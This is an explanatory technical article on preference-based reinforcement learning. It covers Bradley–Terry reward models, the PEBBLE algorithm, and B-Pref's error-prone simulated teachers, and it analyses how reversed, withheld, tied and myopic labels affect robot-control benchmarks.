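# Preference-based reinforcement learning with error-prone simulated teachers

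## Learning a reward function from comparisons of behaviour

Preference-based reinforcement learning (PbRL) is a way of training an agent, such as the controller of a simulated robot, without writing down what counts as good behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, a formula that gives the agent a number at every step, and the agent adjusts its policy (the rule by which it picks actions) to collect as much reward as possible. In PbRL, a teacher compares pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour and picks the better clip. A neural network fits a reward function to those choices, and the agent trains on the network's output. The teacher may be a person, but in most experiments it is a program. The agent learns about its task only through these choices, so wrong ones matter a good deal. Researchers call wrong choices noise, but *Boosting Robustness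 in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Sparsity* (Muslimani, Grooten and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for distracting sensor inputs.

Rewards are hard to write by hand because they have to be functions of what the robot can sense. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of scrambling an egg. Most people can recognise a scrambled egg, but few could define one in terms of joint angles and camera pixels. Engineers sometimes add sensors, such as accelerometers to detect that a door has opened or thermal cameras to detect pouring. Even then, a formula that looks right can reward the wrong behaviour. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, found that a simulated two-legged walker could earn the maximum score on a standard benchmark while walking on one leg. They trained it to use both legs with 200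 comparisons from a person.

Specialists also have trouble writing rewards. The designers of Meta-World, a widely used set of robot-arm tasks, first wrote a reward for picking up an object and placing it, then removed and changed parts of that formula for the other tasks. A second set of formulas later replaced the first. On the pick-and-place task, the old reward rose to about 1,200 per step on success, while the new one stops at 10. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) trained the same algorithms on both sets in *Meta-World+*. One algorithm, learning ten tasks at once, succeeded 26% of the time with the old rewards and 74% with the new.

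Earlier researchers had learned rewards from comparisons on small problems. Christiano and colleagues extended this to deep networks, Atari games and simulated robots. Human raters watched clips of one to two seconds and took three to five seconds to answer. With 900 answers, collected in under an hour, a one-legged simulated robot learned to do backflips, a behaviour for which no reward function existed. The team asked for comparisons because people gave these more consistently than numerical scores. They found that the questions had to continue throughout training. When they collected all the answers at the start, the reward model captured only part of the task. In Pong, for example, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless volleys.

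### From labels to a reward model

A segment σ is a sequence of H consecutive steps, where H is fixed. Each step consists of a state $s_t$ (for a simulated robot, mostly positions and velocities) and the action $a_t$ that the agent took in that state. The teacher receives two segments, σ⁰ and σ¹, and returns a label y. The label is (1, 0) if the teacher prefers σ⁰, (0, 1) if it prefers σ¹ and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie. Each comparison goes into a dataset D as a triple (σ⁰, σ¹, y).

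The reward model $\hat r_\psi$ is a neural network with adjustable weights ψ that predicts a reward for every single step. The labels concern whole segments, so something has to connect the two. Nearly all of this literature uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking items by paired comparison:

$$P_\psi[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r_\psi(s^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r_\psi(s^0_t, a^0_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r_\psi(s^1_t, a^1_t)}$$

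The left side is the predicted probability that the teacher prefers σ¹, which depends only on the difference between the two summed rewards. The probability is 0.5 if the sums are equal, 0.73 if σ¹'s sum is higher by 1, and 0.88 if it is higher by 2. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

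Fitting the reward model is then a classification problem. Training adjusts ψ to minimise the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the model gives a low probability to the teacher's actual choice:

$$\mathcal{L}(\psi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\,y(1)\log P + y(0)\log(1-P)\,\big]$$

Here P is the Bradley–Terry probability that the teacher prefers σ¹, y(0) and y(1) are the two entries of the label, and $\mathbb{E}_D$ is the average over all comparisons in D.

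Wrong labels are troublesome here because they can affect the model's weights more than correct labels do. Suppose the model correctly puts σ¹ ahead by 2. The loss is 0.13 if the label is correct and 2.13 if it is reversed. The weight update depends on the slope of the loss, which equals the probability the model gave to the opposite answer. This is 0.12 for the correct label and 0.88 for the reversed one. The reversed label therefore has about seven times as much effect, and the ratio grows as the model becomes more confident in the right answer.

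To limit the effect of wrong labels, Christiano and colleagues assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time. This replaces P with 0.9P + 0.05 and caps the loss from any one label at about 3. The loss that Lee and colleagues use in PEBBLE does not include this adjustment.

Segment length also affects learning. A label doesn't show which steps made a segment better, so the model has to infer this from many comparisons. Comparing single steps would avoid the problem, but they are hard to judge out of context. Christiano and colleagues found that longer segments were more useful per segment but less useful per frame, and PEBBLE also learned better from longer segments than from single steps.

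### One cycle of PEBBLE

Most later work builds on PEBBLE, an algorithm that begins with exploration and then alternates between fitting the reward and training the agent. In their paper on *RIME*, a method for coping with wrong labels, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) call PEBBLE the "most widely-adopted" backbone.

The exploration phase uses no teacher. An untrained agent twitches at random, and a teacher can say little about two clips of twitching. PEBBLE therefore first trains the policy to visit as wide a range of states as possible, which formally means to maximise the entropy of the states it visits, $\mathcal{H}(s) = -\mathbb{E}[\log p(s)]$. Nobody can compute p(s) directly for a robot with dozens of state variables. A state far from its neighbours is probably in a thinly visited region, however, so the algorithm uses distance as a stand-in and pays the agent

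$$r^{\text{int}}(s_t) = \log \lVert s_t - s_t^k \rVert$$

where $s_t^k$ is the k-th nearest neighbour of $s_t$ among all the states collected so far. This phase lasts about 10,000 steps, a small part of a training run. The policy that comes out of it moves in varied and fairly coherent ways, so the first comparisons carry more information. The original PEBBLE keeps the policy and starts the reward model from random weights; Cheng and colleagues pretrain the reward model as well.

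At regular intervals (every 20,000 steps on the Walker task, or about 20 episodes), training stops for a feedback session, and the algorithm picks pairs to send to the teacher. The most common rule in work on wrong labels is disagreement sampling, which comes from Christiano and colleagues. PEBBLE maintains three reward models with the same architecture. The algorithm draws a large batch of random pairs (ten times as many as it needs, in the 2017 version), computes each model's preference probability for every pair, and keeps the pairs on which the three probabilities vary most. It would therefore choose a pair with predictions of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 over a pair with three predictions of 0.5. Entropy sampling, which PEBBLE used by default, would rank the second pair at the top because it favours pairs with predictions closest to 0.5.

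How much this helps depends on the task. Both rules beat random choice on Quadruped, a four-legged robot and the hardest of PEBBLE's locomotion tasks, but neither did on Walker or Cheetah. Christiano and colleagues reported that disagreement sampling made performance worse on some tasks. In *B-Pref*, a benchmark for PbRL, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) found that both rules picked more near-ties than random choice did but still led to higher returns. Such sampling probably has a drawback when labels are unreliable, because it selects pairs on which the models have no settled prediction, and wrong labels are hardest to spot on those pairs.

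After the session, the three reward models train on all the old and new labels in the dataset D, using the cross-entropy loss above. Each model is a small network with three layers of 256 units. A tanh function keeps every step's predicted reward between −1 and 1, so no single step can dominate a segment.

PEBBLE then relabels the agent's past experience, which is kept in a replay buffer that stores every state, action, next state and reward so far. The stored rewards came from older versions of the reward model and are out of date, so PEBBLE replaces them all with the new model's predictions. Christiano and colleagues had avoided this problem by using learning algorithms that discard old experience, but such algorithms need far more experience to learn. In tests on Quadruped with 1,400 comparisons, relabelling improved performance significantly, and the exploration phase improved it further.

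The last step trains the agent with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues introduced in *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018). A follow-up, *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018), lists three ingredients: separate networks for the policy (the actor) and for the value of actions (the critic), reuse of old experience, and a bonus for keeping the policy random, which aids exploration and stability. The critic $Q_\theta(s,a)$ estimates the total future reward after taking action a in state s, and it learns by shrinking the squared gap between its two sides of the same forecast:

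$$\big(Q_\theta(s_t,a_t) - \hat r_\psi(s_t,a_t) - \gamma \bar V(s_{t+1})\big)^2, \qquad \bar V(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[\bar Q(s,a) - \alpha \log \pi(a\mid s)\big]$$

Here γ (usually 0.99) discounts later rewards, $\bar Q$ is a slowly updated copy of the critic, and α sets the size of the randomness bonus. The actor π then shifts towards actions with high critic values. It collects new experience, and after a fixed number of steps the next feedback session begins.

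A wrong label stays in D and affects every later round of fitting. Relabelling carries any resulting distortion of the reward model into the agent's entire stored history, and the critic then adds up the distorted rewards over many future steps. Cheng and colleagues proved that if the reward model is off by δ on average over the situations that the policy meets, the critic's values are off by at most δ/(1 − γ), or 100δ when γ is 0.99. This worst case requires the reward errors to have the same sign, and the effect is much smaller when they cancel out over time.

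### Tasks, scores and label budgets

Most of the evidence comes from two suites of simulated tasks. One of them, the DeepMind Control Suite, provides the locomotion tasks. *dm_control* (Tassa, Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues, 2020) describes how they are scored. Each step gives a reward between 0 and 1. On Cheetah, for example, the reward grows in proportion to forward speed and reaches 1 at ten metres per second. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, so the return, the sum of these rewards, lies between 0 and 1,000. A return of 1,000 is usually out of reach, but one below 800 is certainly not the best possible.

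Meta-World provides 50 manipulation tasks for a simulated Sawyer robot arm. Its rewards run from 0 to 10 per step in the current version, but Yu, Quillen and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-World*, point out that the amount of reward is a poor guide to whether the arm completed the task. For example, an arm that hovers beside a button collects some reward for being close. They therefore score each task by success rate, where success typically means the object ends up within a small distance of its goal, such as 5 cm.

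Cheng and colleagues use six tasks that recur throughout the research on wrong labels. The last column gives the label budget they set when fewer than 20% of the labels are wrong. The label budget is the number of comparisons allowed in one training run.

| Task | What the agent must do | Score | Label budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | Walk on two legs in a vertical plane | Episode return | 500 |
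| Cheetah | Run on two legs in a vertical plane | Episode return | 500 |
| Quadruped | Walk on four legs | Episode return | 2,000 |
| Button Press | Press a button with a robot arm | Success rate | 10,000 |
| Sweep Into | Sweep a ball into a hole | Success rate | 10,000 |
| Hammer | Hammer a screw into a wall | Success rate | 20,000 |

The B-Pref benchmark has similar budgets of 500 to 2,000 labels for locomotion and 10,000 or 20,000 for manipulation. Its segments are 50 steps long for locomotion and 25 for manipulation. At three to five seconds per answer, a person would need 25 minutes to three hours to label one locomotion run, and 8 to 28 hours to label one manipulation run. Researchers usually repeat each run ten times for every setting they compare. The total labelling time is the practical reason for using simulated teachers, which are programs that answer from the task's true reward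 and can be set to make errors.

Because a simulated teacher has access to the true reward, researchers can also measure how much the agent loses by learning from comparisons. They train a second agent with SAC directly on the true reward and treat its score as the ceiling. PEBBLE also uses SAC, so most of the gap between the two agents' scores comes from the reward model. B-Pref reports locomotion results as the PbRL agent's return divided by the return of the agent trained on the true reward. With an error-free teacher, the gap can close completely. PEBBLE matched SAC on three locomotion tasks with 1,400 comparisons each.

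The ceiling is a convention, though, and agents sometimes exceed it. In the 2017 experiments of Christiano and colleagues, agents trained with 1,400 error-free synthetic labels did slightly better on simulated robot tasks than agents trained with the true reward. This was probably because the learned reward gave credit for behaviour that usually comes just before a high reward, which made it easier to learn from. A score at the ceiling therefore shows that the reward model is good enough to train on, but doesn't prove that it has recovered the true reward.

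## The simulated teachers and their errors

B-Pref's simulated teacher is a program called SimTeacher. Lee and colleagues compared algorithms on four tasks (Walker, Quadruped, Button Press and Sweep Into), with six versions of the teacher and ten runs for each setting. A benchmark of this size would be impractical with human labellers. PEBBLE's runs on the two manipulation tasks alone number 120, each with at least 10,000 comparisons. A person who answered every three seconds would need at least 1,000 hours to label them.

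A simulated teacher also makes experiments repeatable. Two laboratories that hire different raters are testing their algorithms on different teachers, but anyone can run SimTeacher with the published settings. Researchers who use it also have a true reward to score the agent against, which they lack when a person teaches.

Simulated teachers existed before B-Pref, but they made no errors. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used a "synthetic oracle" that always preferred the clip with the higher reward, and the PEBBLE experiments did the same. B-Pref added faults, all of which have a counterpart in the 2017 study. The human raters in that study could answer that two clips were equally good, or that they couldn't compare them. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for a 10% chance of a random answer, because they believed people keep making some errors however obvious the right answer is.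 They noted in a footnote that their model treats a rater as indifferent to when things happen within a clip, and that discounting some of the steps would also be reasonable. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, describe the faultless teacher as the labeller that PbRL research uses most.

### How SimTeacher produces a label

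SimTeacher takes two segments, σ⁰ and σ¹, and has five settings: a skip threshold $\delta_{\text{skip}}$, a tie threshold $\delta_{\text{equal}}$, a rationality constant β, a discount factor γ and an error rate ε. It works from two totals for each segment i, a plain sum of the true rewards and a discounted one:

$$R_i = \sum_{t=1}^{H} r(s^i_t, a^i_t), \qquad G_i = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r(s^i_t, a^i_t)$$

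The program then goes through four steps.

1. **Skip test.** If the larger of $R_0$ and $R_1$ is below $\delta_{\text{skip}}$, the teacher gives no label and the algorithm discards the pair.
2. **Tie test.** If $R_0$ and $R_1$ differ by less than $\delta_{\text{equal}}$, the teacher returns (0.5, 0.5).
3. **Choice.** Otherwise the teacher draws its preference at random. It chooses σ⁰ with the probability

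$$P[\sigma^0 \succ \sigma^1; \beta, \gamma] = \frac{\exp(\beta G_0)}{\exp(\beta G_0) + \exp(\beta G_1)}$$

4. **Flip.** With probability ε, the teacher reports the opposite of its choice.

The third step is the Bradley–Terry model again, with the true reward in place of the learned one and two extra settings. The constant β controls how closely the teacher's choice follows the reward. At β = 0 the teacher picks either clip with equal probability, and as β grows towards infinity, the probability that it picks the clip with the larger total approaches 1. The discount γ controls how much the early part of a clip counts. The last time step has a weight of 1, the one before it γ, the one before that γ², and so on, so all time steps count equally at γ = 1.

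The order of the steps matters when several settings are active. Two equally bad clips produce no label instead of a tie, because the skip test comes first. The flip applies only to definite choices, so it never turns a tie into a preference. Both tests use the unweighted sums even when γ is below 1. A teacher that gives most weight to the end of a clip therefore still uses the whole clip to decide whether to answer.

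Setting a threshold to zero disables its test, because the rewards on these tasks are never negative and no gap is smaller than zero. When two clips then tie exactly, the faultless teacher, as B-Pref defines it, chooses σ¹. The 2017 oracle returned a tie instead, as did the labeller of Metcalf and colleagues. The difference matters in Atari games, where both clips often earn no reward, but it has little effect on tasks that give a graded reward at every step.

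### One pair, six teachers

B-Pref's six standard teachers are SimTeacher with different settings. The Oracle has β → ∞, γ = 1, ε = 0 and both thresholds at zero. Each of the other five changes one of these settings.

Suppose segment A has rewards (1, 1, 0, 0) and segment B has rewards (0, 0, 0.9, 0.9). The agent does well at the start of A and nearly as well at the end of B. The plain sums are 2.0 for A and 1.8 for B.

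| Teacher | Setting that differs from the Oracle | Rule | Answer for A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | None | Prefer the larger $R$ | A |
| Stoc | β = 1 | Prefer A with probability $1/(1+e^{-(R_A-R_B)})$ | A with probability 0.55 |
| Mistake | ε = 0.1 | Reverse the Oracle's label with probability ε | A with probability 0.9 |
| Skip | $\delta_{\text{skip}} > 0$ | Give no label if $\max(R_A, R_B) < \delta_{\text{skip}}$ | No label at a threshold of 2.5 |
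| Equal | $\delta_{\text{equal}} > 0$ | Return a tie if $\lvert R_A - R_B \rvert < \delta_{\text{equal}}$ | Tie at a threshold of 0.25 |
| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | Prefer the larger $G$ | B |

Myopic is the only one of the six teachers that reliably gets this pair wrong. It weights the four steps by 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1, so A's weighted total is 0.729 + 0.81 = 1.54 and B's is 0.81 + 0.9 = 1.71.

B-Pref's appendix lists ε = 0 for the Mistake teacher, but the main text gives 0.1. The appendix value must be a misprint, since it would make Mistake identical to the Oracle.

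The four-step example also understates Myopic's error. B-Pref's locomotion segments have 50 steps, and with γ = 0.9 the first step has a weight of 0.9⁴⁹, or about 0.006. The last ten steps carry 65% of the total weight, and the first half carries 7%. Suppose one clip shows a robot that earns the full reward of 1 per step for 40 steps, then falls and earns nothing, while another shows a robot that lies on the ground for 40 steps and earns the full reward for the last ten. The first clip has four times the total reward, but Myopic prefers the second because its weighted reward is 6.5, compared with 3.4 for the first. Manipulation segments have 25 steps, so the first step has a weight of 0.08 and the same γ causes a smaller error.

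### Thresholds that follow the agent's progress

A fixed threshold would not suit Skip and Equal. A gap of 2 between two clips is large when the agent can barely stand, and small when it walks well. Reward scales also differ between tasks. Lee and colleagues therefore tie both thresholds to the agent's current performance:

$$\delta = \frac{H}{T}\, R_{\text{avg}} \times 0.1$$

Here H is the segment length, T is the episode length and $R_{\text{avg}}$ is the average return of the current policy. Multiplying $R_{\text{avg}}$ by H/T gives the reward of a typical segment, and the threshold is a tenth of that.

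On Walker, H is 50 and T is 1,000. Early in training, when the agent's average return is 100, a typical clip earns 5 and the threshold is 0.5. Once the average return reaches 800, a typical clip earns 40 and the threshold is 4. Given two clips that earn 20 and 22, Equal would express a preference at the earlier stage and label them a tie at the later one.

Skip also becomes more demanding, but it refuses only very poor pairs. When the average return is 800, both clips must earn less than 4 out of a possible 50 for Skip to refuse. Such clips mostly show the agent failing, but they can still appear late in training because the algorithm draws pairs from stored experience that includes the agent's first attempts. A clip worth 3 would pass the test at the earlier stage but not at the later one. The threshold of 2.5 in the worked example is much higher than this rule would produce. A four-step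 clip on these tasks can earn at most 4, so its threshold could never exceed 0.4, and Skip would have answered A.

### Random, systematic and withheld answers

Mistake and Stoc make random errors. If an algorithm showed either teacher the same pair of clips a hundred times, the answers would vary, but the majority would tend to be right if the clips differed in reward. Mistake reverses 10% of labels, whether the clips are nearly identical or one shows a robot walking and the other a robot on its back. Stoc's error rate falls as the gap in reward grows, from 45% at a gap of 0.2 to 27% at 1 and 0.7% at 5. Stoc is less reliable than Mistake for gaps below about 2.2 and more reliable above that.

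*Residual Reward Models* (2025), which uses both teachers, treats Stoc and Mistake as different in kind. It describes Stoc as unbiased but noisy on close comparisons, and Mistake as producing "labels that no reward function can explain". The description of Stoc holds up well. Stoc draws its labels from the same formula that the reward model fits, so a flexible enough model with enough labels would recover the true reward, up to a constant added to every step. Stoc's inconsistency is also informative, because the share of answers favouring clip A on similar pairs shows how large the reward gap is, whereas the Oracle's labels show only which clip is better.

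The claim about Mistake is too strong for small datasets. No reward function can fit every label in a contradictory set, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. But a run with 500 comparisons of mostly different clips probably contains few such sets. A neural network can then fit a reversed label by assigning the wrong reward to a few states, which is worse than failing to fit it.

Stoc's reliability also depends on the scale of the rewards, so its error rate at β = 1 varies between tasks. Take two clips whose rewards differ at every step by 2% of the maximum. On a locomotion task, where the maximum is 1 and segments have 50 steps, the sums differ by 1 and Stoc errs 27% of the time. With Meta-World's current rewards, where the maximum is 10 and segments have 25 steps, the sums differ by 5 and it errs 0.7% of the time. Even with the same teacher settings, an algorithm that favours close pairs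 will receive more wrong answers from Stoc than one that picks pairs at random. Mistake's expected share of wrong labels is 10% in either case, which makes it easier to use in controlled comparisons.

The Myopic teacher's errors are systematic. It always gives the same answer to the same pair, so asking again doesn't help, and collecting more labels reinforces the error. The wrong labels come from pairs in which one clip starts well and the other ends well. If the reward stays constant throughout each clip, discounting shrinks both totals in the same proportion, so the preference doesn't change.

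Stoc and Myopic both produce feature-dependent noise under the strict definition, since their chance of error depends on the clips. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the idea with teachers whose errors depend on features such as how similar the two clips are.

Skip and Equal never label the worse clip as the better one. Skip withholds some answers and leaves the rest correct, so the reward model only loses information about poor behaviour. Equal replaces some preferences with ties. In the worked example, it reports a tie although A is ahead by 0.2. Cheng and colleagues describe such labels as ambiguous, whereas B-Pref counts them as correct. The Bradley–Terry model supports B-Pref's view, because it gives A a probability of 0.55 when the true sums are 2.0 and 1.8. A tie label trains the reward model towards 0.5, while the Oracle's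 label trains it towards 1. A tie therefore describes a close pair more accurately than a definite preference does, and there is little reason to expect Equal to harm learning as Mistake does.

### Teachers with several faults

B-Pref tests one fault at a time so that any drop in performance has a single cause. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that people's behavior may not match any single fault, and note that users of the benchmark can turn on several settings at once.

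Much of the later work has kept the faults separate. Cheng and colleagues concentrate on Mistake because B-Pref had found it especially harmful and they expected a solution to carry over to easier cases. They raise its error rate to as much as 0.3, and caution that B-Pref's faults may differ from those of real people. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2024) tests three teachers on simulated robots. A stochastic one errs mostly when the true preference is unclear, a myopic one gives recent behaviour more weight, and an "irrational" one makes mistakes even on clear pairs. The stochastic teacher divides the reward gap by a temperature τ, which is the same as setting β to 1/τ.

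Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, mix the faults instead. Their simulated users rate single clips as good or bad, depending on whether a score between 0 and 1 exceeds 0.5. For each label, the program applies one of the five faults at random. The study uses two sets of fault strengths, which alter 16% and 28% of the labels.

| Fault | Milder setting | Stronger setting |
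|---|---|---|
| Stochastic | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.85 |
| Mistake | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
| Skip | Delete 10% of labels | Delete 25% of labels |
| Equal | Uncertain within 0.1 of the cutoff | Uncertain within 0.2 of the cutoff |

Some of these faults changed in the move from pairs to single clips. Skip now deletes labels at random, so a missing label no longer indicates poor behaviour. The stochastic fault is much more severe. A score can differ from the cutoff by at most 0.5, so at β = 1 even the clearest clip gets the right label only 62% of the time. B-Pref's β = 1 teacher, by contrast, is almost always right about clear pairs.

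*To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) applies the errors in sequence, so all of them can affect a single label. Its teacher weights the end of each clip more heavily, skips pairs in which neither clip is informative, calls close pairs a tie, draws its preference at random and finally flips some of the results. Unlike SimTeacher, this teacher also uses the weighted totals to decide which pairs to skip. A clip that goes well early and badly late can therefore fail the skip test even though its unweighted total would have passed.

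Faults can partly cancel when they act together. Suppose SimTeacher judges the worked example with β = 1, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and both thresholds at zero. Discounting puts B ahead by 0.17, so Myopic alone would always wrongly pick B. With the random draw, the teacher picks A with probability 0.46, and the flip raises this to 0.47. On a pair that Myopic judges correctly, the same two random faults can only add errors. The damage from a combined teacher is therefore not the sum of the damage from each fault, and an experiment that uses only the combination can't show which fault an algorithm fails to handle.

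## How much each kind of error harms learning

Lee and colleagues ran B-Pref's comparison on two algorithms, PEBBLE and PrefPPO. PrefPPO is their new version of the 2017 method of Christiano and colleagues, and it trains the agent with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard algorithm that discards old experience. Both algorithms began with the exploration phase and chose their questions by disagreement sampling. Each score is an interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the ten runs and averages the rest. One lucky or failed run therefore can't change the score, but a fault that ruins only two of the ten runs doesn't show up.

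PEBBLE and PrefPPO both did fairly well with the Oracle, Skip and Equal teachers, but often did badly with the Mistake and Stoc teachers. PEBBLE beat PrefPPO on most tasks, especially the two robot-arm tasks. On Quadruped, agents trained with the Skip and Equal teachers did better than those trained with the Oracle.

Stoc does poorly even though it draws its labels from the same formula that the reward model fits. That match guarantees a good reward model only when labels are plentiful. Early in locomotion training, two clips of an agent that can barely stand may differ by 0.5 in total reward. Stoc mislabels such a pair 38% of the time, almost four times as often as Mistake. It makes fewer errors as the agent's clips become more varied, but the early labels stay in the dataset.

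*Residual Reward Models* reports that PEBBLE with the Stoc teacher reached a 72% success rate on Button Press after 300,000 steps, while SAC with the true reward reached 99%. Some of that gap may come from the short training. In the experiments of Cheng and colleagues, PEBBLE receives 50 labels every 5,000 steps on this task, so it needs a million steps to use a budget of 10,000 labels.

### PEBBLE's scores with each teacher

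B-Pref presents its results as plots, but Cheng and colleagues published numbers for PEBBLE with every standard teacher except Stoc. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of five runs. Scores for Walker and Quadruped are episode returns, and scores for the other two tasks are success rates in percent.

| Teacher | Walker | Quadruped | Button Press | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 877 ± 44 | 620 ± 194 | 100 ± 0 | 37 ± 45 |
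| Equal | 931 ± 18 | 743 ± 107 | 100 ± 0 | 53 ± 34 |
| Skip | 904 ± 27 | 776 ± 66 | 100 ± 0 | 55 ± 34 |
| Myopic | 763 ± 166 | 623 ± 200 | 99.8 ± 0.4 | 48 ± 40 |
| Mistake, 10% | 749 ± 123 | 292 ± 166 | 93 ± 11 | 37 ± 41 |
| Mistake, 20% | 490 ± 252 | 171 ± 26 | 22 ± 15 | 20 ± 18 |
| Mistake, 30% | 230 ± 172 | 125 ± 38 | 18 ± 25 | 16 ± 12 |

The three Mistake rows use the label budgets that Cheng and colleagues set for error rates below 20%. The same budgets presumably apply to the other four teachers.

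The Myopic teacher lowered PEBBLE's score only on Walker, where the spread between runs also grew from 44 to 166. This fits the teacher's errors, which occur only when the reward changes partway through a clip in the pair, for example because a robot falls or recovers.

Skip and Equal scored above the Oracle on all three tasks where PEBBLE had room to improve, but the evidence from any one task is weak. On Quadruped, Skip's lead of 156 points is less than twice its standard error, so chance could explain it. That is less likely because Lee and colleagues saw the same effect on Quadruped with ten runs. The benefit may be specific to PEBBLE. Cheng and colleagues also tested MRN, a variant of PEBBLE from *Meta-Reward-Net* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2022). On Quadruped, MRN scored 683 with the Oracle, 667 with Equal and 653 with Skip. On Hammer, its success rate was 67% with the Oracle, 44% with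 Equal and 52% with Skip.

### Why a withheld answer may help

Lee and colleagues describe Skip as leaving out pairs with similar behaviour, but their program leaves out pairs in which both clips score poorly. A skipped pair still uses up one of the session's questions. Skip's agents therefore had fewer labels than the Oracle's agents on Quadruped, but they did better.

The likely reason is that the Oracle's answers exaggerate small differences. Suppose two clips show a robot lying on the ground, and their true rewards are 1.0 and 1.2 out of 50. The Oracle prefers the second clip, and its label is the same as if it had preferred walking to falling. To assign this label a probability of 90%, the reward model has to score the second clip 2.2 higher, which is eleven times the true gap. An even larger gap would lower the cross-entropy loss further. After many such labels, the model may assign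 quite different rewards to different ways of lying on the ground, perhaps because of a leg movement that has nothing to do with walking.

Skip and Equal both prevent this. Once the agent averages a return of 300, their thresholds are 1.5. Skip then gives no label for the pair and Equal labels it a tie, so the model doesn't learn a large gap from either. This would matter most on a hard task such as Quadruped, where the agent probably spends much of its training on poor behaviour. Neither group of researchers tested this explanation directly, which could be done by comparing the learned rewards of poor states under the Oracle and under Skip.

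### Whether 10% of wrong labels is ruinous

Later papers often cite B-Pref for the claim that a small share of wrong labels greatly harms learning. Cheng and colleagues write that a 10% corruption rate "can dramatically degrade the performance". *TREND* (2025), which presents a method for correcting labels from vision-language models, repeats the claim in milder words. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) instead cites Sun and colleagues for the finding that Bradley–Terry reward models degrade when the error rate exceeds 10%. B-Pref tested the Mistake teacher only at 10%, so its results can show harm at that rate but not where the harm begins or how fast it grows.

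PEBBLE's scores support the claim on only one of the four tasks. With 10% of labels reversed, PEBBLE lost 53% of its Oracle score on Quadruped, 15% on Walker, 7% on Button Press and 2% on Hammer. Hammer is a poor test, though, because PEBBLE succeeded only 37% of the time even with perfect labels, and the standard deviation of 45 percentage points means that some runs nearly always succeeded while others nearly always failed.

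At 20%, the losses were severe on every task: 44% on Walker, 47% on Hammer, 72% on Quadruped and 78% on Button Press. Going from 20% to 30% halved the remaining Walker score but changed little on Button Press, where little of the score remained.

The sudden drop on Button Press, from 93% to 22%, is probably due to the scoring, which counts an episode as a success only if the arm presses the button. A slightly distorted reward model can still lead the arm to the button, but with a little more distortion the arm may stop just short and score zero. Returns on Walker decline more smoothly because a robot that walks slowly or stumbles still earns part of the reward.

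The same error rate can also give very different results on the same task. With 10% of labels reversed on Button Press, PEBBLE succeeded 93% of the time in the experiments of Cheng and colleagues, while MRN succeeded only 16% of the time in *Residual Reward Models*. With 15% reversed, MRN's success rate was 2%. The studies used different algorithms and training times, and MRN trained for only 500,000 steps, but the label budget may matter more. Elsewhere in *Residual Reward Models*, MRN receives 100 labels for Button Press. If it had the same budget here, its reward model learned from about 90 correct labels, compared with about 9,000 for PEBBLE's. Error rates are therefore hard to interpret without knowing the task, the algorithm and the number of labels.

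### From a wrong label to a wrong value

Errors harm learning through the cross-entropy loss, which gives the most weight to labels to which the reward model assigns a low probability. If the model gives the better clip a probability of P, a correct label raises the predicted reward gap between the clips with strength 1 − P, and a reversed label lowers it with strength P. The ratio of the second strength to the first grows exponentially with the gap, so when the model scores the better clip 4 higher, a reversed label has about 55 times the effect of a correct one.

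A reversed label can pull strongly on the reward model without ruining it. If ten pairs are so similar that the network has to treat them alike, and one of the ten labels is reversed, the pulls balance when 9(1 − P) = P, where P is the predicted probability that the better clip is preferred. P then settles at 0.9, and the better clip's predicted reward stays 2.2 above the other's. With two reversed labels the gap settles at 1.4, and with three at 0.85. If every pair had many near-copies in the dataset, uniform noise would shrink the differences between predicted rewards but leave the order of the clips intact, so the agent could still learn the right behaviour.

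With a small dataset, the network can fit each wrong label separately instead of compromising in this way. At an error rate of 10%, a Walker run with 500 labels contains about 50 reversed ones, and the network has more than 130,000 weights between its 256-unit layers alone. Earlier research on image classifiers and other deep networks, which Cheng and colleagues cite, found that such networks learn general patterns first and memorise wrong labels later. PEBBLE's reward model has time to do both, because it trains on all the old labels again after every session. Cheng and colleagues count 150 to 200 passes over the data in a Walker run.

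To fit a reversed label, the network has to raise the predicted reward of some steps in the worse clip or lower it for some steps in the better one. The predicted rewards of similar states change too. If the worse clip shows a stumble, the network may now give stumbling too much reward. Relabelling then copies the new rewards into the replay buffer, and the critic learns from them. The error can partly correct itself, because an agent that stumbles more often produces more clips of stumbling, and most of the teacher's answers about these will be right. But correcting it uses up part of a fixed label budget.

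The theorem of Cheng and colleagues limits how far an average reward error of δ can grow in the critic. The proof adds up the error over time. It contributes at most δ at the current step, γδ at the next step, γ²δ at the one after, and so on:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\rho^\pi}\big|Q^\pi_\psi - Q^\pi_*\big| \;\le\; \delta + \gamma\delta + \gamma^2\delta + \dots \;=\; \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $Q^\pi_\psi$ and $Q^\pi_*$ are the values of policy π under the learned reward and the true reward, and $\rho^\pi$ stands for the states and actions that π visits.

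At γ = 0.99, the bound on the value error and the true values both grow by a factor of 100, so the relative error bound stays the same. For example, a robot that earns a reward of 1 at every step has a value of 100. If δ is 0.05, the average value error is at most 5, which is 5% of the true value, the same percentage as for the reward.
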